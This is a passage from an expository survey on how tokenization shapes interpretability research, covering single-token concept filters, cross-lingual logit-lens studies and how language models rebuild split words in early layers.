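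Which technical words pass the filter depends on the tokenizer's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of odd vocabulary entries, lists *affidav* as a token in the Pythia model. It is almost certainly a by-product of the merges that built *affidavit*. Pythia's tokenizer learned its vocabulary from the Pile, which includes many US court opinions, so a legal term could be frequent enough to get its own token. The model Command R+ has a token for *ephritidae*, most of the scientific name for a family of fruit flies. A filtered list of specialist terms can therefore reflect the tokenizer's training text more than the terms' importance in their field.

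The filter may also remove more of the names that a model knows little about. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the coordinates of about 48,000 towns and cities, and split each name into tokens with a tokenizer. The model located places more accurately when their names had more characters per token. They suspect this is because a town that appears often in the training data gets longer tokens and the model also learns more about it. If this pattern holds for other subjects, a test restricted to single-token items will overstate what a model knows, as LAMA probably did.

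### Tokens that make poor concepts

An item that passes the filter is not necessarily a good concept. Gemma 2 splits *admit* into *ad* and *mit*, so the unembedding row for *ad* has to produce a high score whenever *admit* comes next, as well as when the text is about advertising. A direction computed from that row is therefore a compromise between unrelated uses. Valois and colleagues point out that the same two pieces in reverse order form the Spanish word *mitad* ("half"), and that *mit* by itself is Polish for "myth".

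A researcher can reduce this problem by checking how many longer words begin with a token. The check does not help with ordinary ambiguity. *Spring*, for example, can mean a season, a coil or a source of water. Because the filter favours frequent words, which tend to have more meanings than rare ones, it probably raises the share of ambiguous items in a concept set.

Other tokens are poor concepts because the model has hardly learned them. The tokenizer and the model are often trained on different texts, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's training text to get its own token but almost never appear in the model's. A well-known example is the GPT-2 token *SolidGoldMagikarp*.

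Land and Bartolo developed a way to find under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output vectors, they look for tokens with unusually short input vectors, because a vector that training rarely updates stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, they look for tokens whose vectors resemble those of known unused entries. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

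This test typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. It found 67 such tokens in GPT-2 XL but 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo attribute the difference to GPT-J's training data being less like the text used to build the tokenizer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the test confirmed 556 of 128,256 tokens.

These tokens pose little risk to a hand-made concept set, because most are usernames, fragments of code or pieces of words that no one would choose. They are a more serious problem for a researcher who takes every token in the vocabulary as a candidate. A lens has a direction for each of these tokens too, and training has done little to give those directions a meaning.

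### Larger vocabularies and multi-word tokens

A larger vocabulary has more single-token words, but their number grows more slowly than the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about eight times as many tokens as Llama 2 but only about three times as many single-token words in Busigin and Pinter's list. Many of the extra tokens are for other languages, code and variants of words that already have a token.

GPT-2 does worse than Llama 2 in the same list, although its vocabulary is more than 50% larger. A likely reason is that Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space before the first word and GPT-2's does not. Many words that are one token in the middle of a GPT-2 sentence may therefore have failed the test when they stood alone. Researchers should apply the filter to words in the position where their prompts will use them.

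Liu and colleagues found that a larger vocabulary compresses text better only up to around 50,000 tokens, where the benefit levels off. Beyond that size, ordinary BPE adds increasingly rare strings. These barely change the number of tokens in a typical page, but they can matter a great deal for a concept set, because rare words are the ones the filter was removing.

A multi-word name can be a single token only if the tokenizer allows tokens to span several words. SuperBPE first runs ordinary BPE up to a chosen vocabulary size, such as 180,000 tokens, and then allows tokens to cross spaces until the vocabulary reaches 200,000. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this tokenizer. It scored 4 percentage points higher on average over 30 tasks than a model with an ordinary BPE tokenizer and the same training budget.

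Few of the new tokens are likely to be the names that researchers are missing. Among two- to four-word tokens, the most common pattern is a noun followed by a preposition, such as *case of* or *hint of*. Other tokens include *discovered the*, *by accident* and *on the other hand*. The second stage still selects by frequency, so it favours everyday phrases over technical terms.

SuperBPE also makes a word's tokenization depend on the words around it. One of its tokens is *the earth*, so *earth* may have its own position in one sentence and share a position with *the* in another. A researcher who has checked that *earth* is a single token would still need to check every prompt. Training time is no longer much of an obstacle to using such tokenizers. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, cut the time to train SuperBPE on a gigabyte of text to about ten minutes,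 a speed-up of more than 600 times.

### Comparing several models

The filter is stricter when a word must be one token in every model under study, because the shared list can't be longer than the shortest individual list. If a study includes both GPT-2 and Gemma 2, at most 7,521 of the 28,006 words that are single tokens in Gemma 2 can remain, a loss of at least 73%.

The loss is smaller for a short list of familiar words, but still noticeable. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used 75 English words chosen to vary in token count. Of these, 55 are one token in Llama 3.1 and 66 are one token in Gemma 2, so between 46 and 55 are one token in both. Adding more models can only shorten the list, and the words most likely to remain are those that were common in every tokenizer's training text.

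Using a separate list for each model avoids this loss but makes scores harder to compare. As a compromise, researchers can report results on both the shared list and each model's full list. If the two sets of results lead to different conclusions, the choice of words is affecting the outcome.

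## What does the filter do to non-English concepts?

The single-token filter removes more words in most other languages than it does in English, and nearly all words in some. Most tokenizers learn their vocabularies largely from English and other Latin-alphabet text, so words in other languages are less likely to be frequent enough to get their own token.

### How many more tokens other languages need

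Researchers usually measure the gap by running a tokenizer on the same text in two languages. The tokenization premium, introduced by Petrov and colleagues in 2023, is the number of tokens in one language's version divided by the number in the English version. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) compared prices across languages, since companies charge for their models by the token. It extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese costs to 21 more languages.

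The gap persists in newer tokenizers. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured the premium for Qwen3, a 2025 model, in 111 languages. The table shows some of the languages they then studied more closely. They chose these partly for their high premiums, so the sample isn't representative. The last column counts the words that occurred at least five times in 10,000 text sequences but had no token of their own.

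| Language | Tokens needed (English = 1) | Frequent words without their own token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 97 |
| Vietnamese | 1.43 | 1,256 |
| Hungarian | 2.13 | 2,904 |
| Serbian | 2.36 | 3,441 |
| Persian | 2.62 | 3,772 |
| Amharic | 4.12 | 9,895 |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 4,342 |
| Gujarati | 6.80 | 5,101 |
| Burmese | 9.02 | 3,135 |
| Odia | 9.79 | 4,253 |

A language's script predicts its premium better than the amount of available text does. Hindi has plenty of text but needs more than four times as many tokens as English. Māori has far less text, and Qwen3 does not officially support it, but it uses the Latin alphabet and has a premium of only 2.33. One reason is that tokenizers break characters from poorly covered scripts into bytes, and a single character can take three bytes. Qwen3.5 and Tiny Aya, both from 2026, do better than Qwen3 in several languages, but non-Latin scripts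 are still at a disadvantage.

The premium does not directly give the share of words that pass the filter, because a few very long words can raise the average. For the highest premiums, though, the share must be tiny. The English and Odia texts have similar numbers of characters. If Qwen3 averages about 4.45 characters per token in English, as the ordinary BPE tokenizer that Liu and colleagues tested does, it averages only about half a character per token in Odia, so hardly any Odia word can be a single token.

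The word counts in the table also show a large gap, although they come from different texts and depend on where each language puts spaces. Burmese usually puts spaces between phrases, so fewer of its strings repeat, which probably explains its low count. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so the filter treats even an ordinary word like *sinh viên* ("student") as a multi-word name. Vietnamese therefore loses many words even though its premium is modest.

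### Do models work in English internally?

The filter can also affect what researchers conclude about a model. A good test case is whether models work internally in English when prompted in another language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* using the Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

The researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that were single tokens and had a single-token English translation. They found 139 and translated them into French, German and Russian without requiring single tokens. They dropped translations that began with the same token as the English word, such as French *photographier*, which shares *photo* with *photograph*, because the lens output would not have shown which of the two languages the word was in.

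The models had to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. A translation prompt might give four French words with their Chinese translations and then ask for the Chinese for *fleur* ("flower"). At each layer $j$, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector $h^{(j)}$ at the last position and added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right answer in a given language:

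$$P(\text{language} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P\big(t \mid h^{(j)}\big).$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$. For English *flower*, the set $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ contains tokens such as *f*, *fl*, *flow* and *flower* itself. When the tokenizer splits a word, using this set is a form of first-token scoring.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese nor the English answer had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English answer then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese answer overtook it only near the end. The pattern was similar for French, German and Russian and for all three model sizes. The only exception was the Chinese repetition task, where Chinese rose at least as early as English.

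Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 works with abstract concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first. They measured how closely its internal vectors align with the token directions in the unembedding, and found that the alignment in the middle layers was only about 20% of that between typical tokens. The logit lens therefore misses much of what these vectors contain.

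### Fewer words, and less typical ones

The word lists in this study show how much a strict single-token filter would have removed.

| Language | Words in the repetition task | Single tokens in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (by selection) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 (1%) |

These shares are probably too high for each language as a whole, because the lists consist of translations of common words. Scoring the first token of each word made it possible to keep words that span several tokens. Requiring single tokens would have left too few Russian words for precise estimates and made Estonian impossible to study.

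The filter also makes the remaining words less typical, and first-token scoring cannot fix this. Every concept in the study needed a single-token name in both Chinese and English, which favours everyday things like flowers, mountains and snow. The study therefore excluded concepts without a convenient English name, though these might be the least likely to show an English bias.

The rule against shared first tokens has the opposite effect, removing words that look like their English translations. This probably explains why the French list is so short. The removed words may also be the ones whose French and English versions are hardest to separate inside the model.

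### Including words of several tokens

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) started from 200 easily pictured words and did not require them to be single tokens in any language. They took synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet and added up the probabilities of the synonyms' first tokens. For "shop" in French, for example, they accepted *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce*. They still had to drop pairs of concepts whose words shared a first token, because first-token probabilities could not distinguish them.

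They also used activation patching. In one experiment, Llama-2 7B had to translate one word from German to Italian and a different word from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second:

- Up to layer 11, the copied vector made no difference, and the model still gave the second prompt's word in Chinese.
- From layers 12 to 16, it tended to give the second prompt's word in Italian.
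- In later layers, it gave the first prompt's word in Italian.

The model therefore seems to settle on the output language before the concept, which suggests that it represents them at least partly separately.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether different languages share a concept. They averaged the vectors at a word's last token across translation prompts for five language pairs, then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different concept. The model produced the Chinese word for the inserted concept, with a higher probability than when they inserted a vector from a single language pair. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the word harder to recover. Averaging over different prompts for the same language pair brought no such improvement. The benefit of averaging across languages also appeared in other models, including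 Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

These experiments still relied on first-token scoring, but Dumas and colleagues ran another that did not. They had the model write a definition of the concept represented by an averaged vector, and compared the whole definition with those in BabelNet. The definitions were about as good as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word. This is good evidence that models share simple concepts across languages, and it doesn't depend on the concept having a single-token name. It does not show whether the shared concepts are closer to English. Dumas and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

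Other researchers have found an English bias in longer text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. The English equivalent appeared for 41% of Mandarin words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. It appeared most often for nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama 3.1, it rarely appeared for grammatical words such as *the*.

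In the same study, the researchers also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their internal activations. When the output was in another language, vectors computed from English sentences still worked better than vectors computed from sentences in that language. Steering counted as successful if the right word appeared in the generated sentence, so the score did not depend on the word's first token. But the models had seen far more English in training, and their English vectors may have been cleaner. The researchers also list differences in token count between languages as a limitation.

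Other studies changed the scoring. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) added up synonyms in 13 languages using Dumas and colleagues' dataset, and *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) estimated the probability of a whole answer at intermediate layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) scored entire scripts, so any Cyrillic token counted towards Russian. When the model translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% of the probability until layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Patching also suggested that the middle layers default to English and other well-represented Latin-script languages. Some of this default may have come from the prompt, though, because the source language was English.

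### Does the lens itself favour English?

A lens that ranks tokens could show an English bias even if the model had none. Suppose a vector represents a flower without favouring any language. English has an unembedding row for the whole word *flower*. If the tokenizer splits the Russian word, the lens can score it only by its first token, whose row it shares with other words. *Flower* may therefore match the vector better because it has its own row. First-token scoring can also make the Russian word's score too high, since a very short token may gain probability from unrelated words.

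Missing tokens can't be the whole explanation. Every Chinese word in Wendler and colleagues' lists had its own token, yet English still came first in translation and gap-filling. The researchers suggest that the detour through English may still be weaker when a language has its own tokens, because Chinese rose so early in the repetition task. Their Estonian results count against this idea, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of that task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

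A more direct test would compare single-token and split words within the same language. The German list has 45 single-token words and 59 split ones, so it would have allowed this comparison, but Wendler and colleagues report only combined results. The effect of token count on the English signal therefore remains uncertain.

Some of the English signal depends on the measuring method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a probe that does not use the vocabulary. At each layer, they fitted one cluster of internal vectors per language and checked which cluster a new vector resembled most. In open-ended questions, this probe assigned much less probability to English than the logit lens did, and more to the language of the question. The difference was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

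The cluster probe isn't necessarily more accurate, because it learns from text in each language and may recognise the prompt's script or tokenization rather than the language in which the model represents the answer. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the model and that neither reveals its true internal language. They also found that in translations between non-English languages, the English signal was weaker in Aya-23 than in Llama-2, and weaker still in the more multilingual Apertus.

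The J-lens has a similar problem. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one version of the lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same internal vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, the two versions ranked different tokens first for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for two versions fitted on different texts in the same language. The choice of fitting text could also change which language the model appeared to be using, though less often when the lens was fitted on more text.

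A lens may also be unable to distinguish two non-English languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) investigated when models switch between English and Japanese, but it classified tokens only as English or non-English because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

Wendler and colleagues found an English signal in Llama-2. That finding has held up, and the evidence for shared concepts has become stronger. It is much less certain that multilingual models in general think in English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) still describes two competing views: that models translate into English to reason, and that their shared concepts merely lie closer to English.

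### Rebuilding split words in other languages

A missing token matters less if the model can combine the pieces of a word into one representation. Mehta and colleagues tested this kind of detokenization in 14 languages. They took the internal vector at each piece of a split word and inserted it into a prompt in which they asked the model to repeat something. They counted the word as rebuilt if the output began with the whole word for any piece at any layer.

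Researchers found examples in languages from English to Gujarati. The model often builds a word gradually: Qwen3's tokenizer splits *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*, and the model has assembled *Lay* by the first layer and the full name by the fifth. The success rate was generally lower in larger text samples, which contain more rare words. The test is lenient because each word has many chances to succeed. It shows that a vector identifies the word, but not that the model understands it.

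Mehta and colleagues used these results for vocabulary expansion, which adds new tokens to an existing model. They added words that the model could already rebuild, whereas the usual approach adds the most frequent missing strings. They derived each new token's vector from the model's internal representation of the word. This worked better than averaging the vectors of the word's pieces for most non-Latin scripts, but averaging worked best for Latin-script languages. One plausible reason is that pieces in poorly covered scripts are often single characters or bytes, which carry little meaning.

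FragMend adds whole words to the vocabulary, as well as the fragments that a model assembles along the way, such as *Lay*. It added two to three times as many entries as using whole words alone, and made tokenization up to three times as efficient for low-resource languages such as Burmese. For Hindi, Gujarati and Serbian, performance was no worse than when adding only whole words. The method worked less well for languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, such as Amharic, probably because the model's internal representations of their words are weaker.

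Mehta and colleagues expanded a model's vocabulary by training vectors for the new tokens without changing the rest of the model. This could in principle let researchers use single-token methods on more languages, but a lens would then depend on how well the new vectors represent the words.

The more detailed evidence on how detokenization works comes from English, the only language Busigin and Pinter used in their study of twelve models. Researchers could repeat the experiments in Chinese, but in languages like Odia they would find hardly any of the single-token words the method requires.

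## How does a language model put a split word back together?

Findings on single-token words would carry over to split words more easily if a model ended up with much the same internal vector whether the word was split or not. For common words, it usually does. In its early layers, the model combines the pieces into one representation at the position of the last piece. Researchers still disagree about how this works, and the most detailed experiments cover only words that the single-token filter would have kept.

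### Early evidence

The term *detokenization* dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues found neurons (the individual units of an MLP) that responded to *Libertarian*. Their tokenizer split this word into *Libert* and *arian*, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a more systematic search in the Pythia models for neurons that respond to a two-word compound, such as *social security*, but not to either word in other combinations. The researchers tested 21 compounds and found many neurons that seemed to fit this description almost perfectly. On a larger body of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences. For example, one that responded to *prime factors* also responded to *International Coven*.

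The researchers argue that a model has to spread each word combination over several neurons because there are far more combinations than neurons. When they added up the activity of three neurons, the total separated *social security* almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Searching for one neuron per split word or phrase would therefore probably fail, even if the model represented every such word and phrase.

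Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers did little harm to the models' predictions, but deleting the first layer ruined them. Early layers also directed more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers did.

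This evidence is only indirect. The first layer could be essential for other reasons, and the previous five tokens usually include other words as well as pieces of the current one. Lad and colleagues call their framework tentative and say the stages overlap.

### Reading the whole word from its last piece

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether the vector at a word's last piece identifies the whole word. It mainly used Llama 2 7B and found similar patterns in three other models.

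They first tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A simple classifier labelled the model's vector for each last piece as word or nonword, based on the four most similar vectors in its training set. It did little better than chance in the first layers, but was right 89% of the time by layer 13. With the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61%, so the difference appears mainly once the word is complete. The real words misclassified as nonwords were often rare and complex, such as *Unitarianism*.

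Next, they artificially split single-token words such as *cats* into smaller pieces (*ca* and *ts*) and fed these to the model. The words came from Wikipedia articles, and the preceding 100 tokens were included as context. At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the vector at the last piece. This was a version of the logit lens that used the input embeddings, because the aim was to identify the current word, not the next one. In another version of the test, they introduced a typo, which also makes the tokenizer split the word.

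Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry to look for, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for them. They prompted the model to repeat each word from its vector alone, as in the later tests by Mehta and colleagues.

| Words | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | About 40% | 66% |
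| Naturally split words | 64% | 77.4% |

Most words became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The lower figure for naturally split words does not prove the model handles them worse, because the tests differ. An artificially split word passes if its entry is the closest match, whereas a naturally split word passes only if the model spells it out correctly. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of naturally split words that never passed may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary. The model could also represent some of these words in a way this method fails to extract.

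A further experiment shows that the model can use the rebuilt vectors as words. Kaplan and colleagues added them to Llama 2's vocabulary. They trained a small correction to the new vectors but left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of all tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. When they instead averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, accuracy fell to 47.3%.

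### What happens to the original pieces

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied the same process by measuring what information about the pieces can no longer be read from a vector. Llama 2 splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means "north" or "east". If the model replaces such pieces with a representation of the word, the pieces should become harder to detect.

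Researchers trained probes to use the vector at one position to predict the token there or at a nearby position. They applied the probes to the last tokens of 80,606 split words from Wikipedia. At these tokens, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it fell rapidly in the early layers. Multi-word names showed the same drop, but other tokens did not.

Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, but the information about the pieces probably survives. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to write out 64% of naturally split words from a single vector taken at layers 5 to 7, which would be impossible if the spelling had disappeared. A more cautious reading is that the model stops storing the pieces in the format it uses for ordinary tokens.

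Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a way of finding a model's implicit vocabulary, meaning the sequences of tokens that it treats as units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} w(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The weight $w(t,i)$ is $1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the start. The negative weight helps to find the right boundaries. *Calgary*, for example, consists of *Cal*, *g* and *ary*. If a probe can no longer recover *Cal* from the vector at *g*, the score of the full name rises but the score of *g* + *ary* alone falls.

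An algorithm then divides a document into non-overlapping sequences, choosing the highest-scoring ones first. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, *dramatic* scored 0.582, while the meaningless fragment *, and fast whole* scored 0.016.

This could give researchers a concept set that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but the lists are far from complete. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B and 900 for Llama 3 8B. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 list, but the method found fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles for that model. They made up only 5% of the Llama 3 list, which contained more long phrases and pieces of code.

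These figures are hard to interpret because there is no independent list of the units a model uses. A phrase such as *gold medalists* could be a true unit or a mistake. Feucht and colleagues tested only English text and Llama models.

### How attention connects the pieces

Only attention can bring information from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much the second piece attends to the first in 5,571 naturally split two-token words and, for comparison, how much single-token words attend to the token before them.

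In layers 1 and 2, attention to the preceding token was higher for the split words. It then fell by up to about 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower than for single-token words. The model seems to collect information from the first piece early and then mostly stop attending to it. But attention weights show only where information could come from, not how the model uses it.

Kamoda and colleagues found a way to study this step without running the model at all. They analysed the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where each input vector is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position vector $p$. An attention head gives position $j$ a score that determines how much information position $i$ takes from it. After some simplification, the score is

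$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j},$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights of the head and $\sigma$ comes from normalisation. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^\top$ divided by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, measures the affinity between two tokens, and researchers can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary.

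For the token *iens*, head 7's highest affinity among all 50,257 tokens is for *sap*, which completes *sapiens*. *Al*, as in *Aliens*, comes second. For *Jackson*, the top tokens include *Peter*, *Jesse* and *Michael*.

Kamoda and colleagues then used AUROC, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, to check whether each head's affinities match the token pairs that occur often in web text. Head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, mainly because it gives the highest affinity to copies of the same token. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so a head like 7 attends to tokens that are both close and likely to belong with the current one.

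This method needs no concept set, so it has no filter to bias the result. But it covers only attention, in one layer of one small model, and separating the token and position terms relies on how GPT-2 encodes position. Heads also score higher in the comparison with web text for recognising frequent pairs, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare words.

### Testing cause and effect with artificial splits

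Busigin and Pinter give the most detailed account of the process. Most of their experiments use Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so their Layer 1 is the second layer.

Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of an artificially split word, $h_{\text{split}}$, and the vector for its single-token form, $h_{\text{single}}$, near the end of the model:

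$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{\text{split}}^{(30)},\; h_{\text{single}}^{(30)}\big).$$

A value near 1 means that the model produces almost the same vector for the split word as for the unsplit one. When canonicity is higher, the model also tends to make the same next-token prediction for both. Its top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

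Whether a model recovers a split word depends on where the word is cut, and the cut that looks natural to a person does not always work better. When Llama 2 receives *advanced* as *ad* + *vanced*, it predicts continuations such as *technology*, much as it does for the whole word. When it receives *advance* + *d*, it predicts *raft* and *iet*, apparently because it treats the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. Similarly, after *media* + *n* it predicts *ation*, as in *nation*, instead of words that usually follow *median*.

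To find out which parts of the model put a split word back together, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece. In some pairs the last piece is the same. For example, *po* + *or* succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.91, while *err* + *or* fails, with 0.48. The same vector enters the model at *or* in both cases, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. In other pairs the first piece is the same, so the difference must start with the last piece. For example, *fo* + *lder* succeeds, with 0.94, while *fo* + *od* fails, with 0.51.

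They then took one component's output at the last piece of the successful word, patched it in at the last piece of the failed word, and measured how similar the result was to the successful word's single-token vector. A patch that closes 100% of the gap would make the result for *err* + *or* as similar to the vector for *poor* as the result for *po* + *or* is.

- When the words had the same last piece, copying the Layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component.
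- When the words had the same first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, because it was already nearly the same for both words. Copying the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

These results suggest that attention brings in information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The two experiments complement each other because each holds constant the part that the other tests.

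Busigin and Pinter also checked whether the attention result was specific to split words. They repeated the patch on ordinary two-word sequences with the same second word, such as *the cat* and *a cat*, using a measure that works for both kinds of sequence. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. In the pairs with the same last piece, the attention patch raised agreement with the successful word's usual next-token prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word barely changed it. The successful splits themselves agreed with that prediction 60.4% of the time, so one attention output accounts for a large part of the effect but not all of it.

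Three attention heads make most of attention's contribution. They push the vector only slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. So attention supplies some information about the first piece, and a representation of the whole word appears only after the MLP has processed that information.

### Words with more than two pieces

Longer words take more layers, but the increase is small. Busigin and Pinter measured the first layer at which the vector at the last piece could close 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. The distance from the differing piece to the last piece also matters. When two three-piece words differed only in the middle, the model reached the threshold at Layer 3, two layers earlier than when they differed at the start.

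The middle pieces help pass along information from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at the middle positions of a successful word with those from a failed word. Both words had the same tokens at these positions, so the replacement could do damage only by removing what the positions had picked up from the first piece. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position relayed most of its information within two or three layers, and the next position followed about one layer later.

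Researchers who study only the last piece of a long word may get a vector that represents only part of the word if they take the vector from the first few layers, where the relevant information is still moving between positions.

### Differences between models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers varied widely. It varied with how a model encodes token order. Some older models add a learned vector for each absolute position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama and Gemma use, makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, another distance-based method, lowers attention scores as the distance grows. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

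| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed after Layer 1, two pieces | Layer that reaches 80%, two pieces | Layer that reaches 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
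| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training data but encode position differently. GPT-J closes about 20 times as much of the gap as GPT-Neo after Layer 1. The two models also differ in size, but size does not explain the pattern across the other models. The small Pythia 410M, for instance, needs only three layers for two-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that distance-based encoding lets an attention head target the previous token directly, whereas a model with learned positions first has to determine which token that is, but they have not tested this. Whatever the cause, GPT-2 is a poor guide to when newer models detokenize. A researcher who applies a lens at the same early layer in GPT-2 and Llama could find a whole word in one and separate pieces in the other.

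### Predicting whether a split will succeed

If the model does most of the work early, the early vectors should already show whether it has succeeded. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe on the last piece. They took the splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity and used the direction between the two groups' average vectors:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}.$$

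A vector's score is its projection onto $\hat{d}$. At Layer 2 of Llama 2, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time when words appeared on their own (an AUROC of 0.94). The AUROC was 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

The test is easier than real use would be because it leaves out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. But once trained, the probe needs only the vector at the last piece, so a researcher could apply it to words that have no single-token form. It is unknown whether its scores would mean the same thing for those words.

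### Does the model look words up or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention gathers the pieces and that the MLP is essential to forming the word. But Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLP retrieves the word from an inner lexicon, a store of known words in the model's weights, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it composes the word continuously from the available information.

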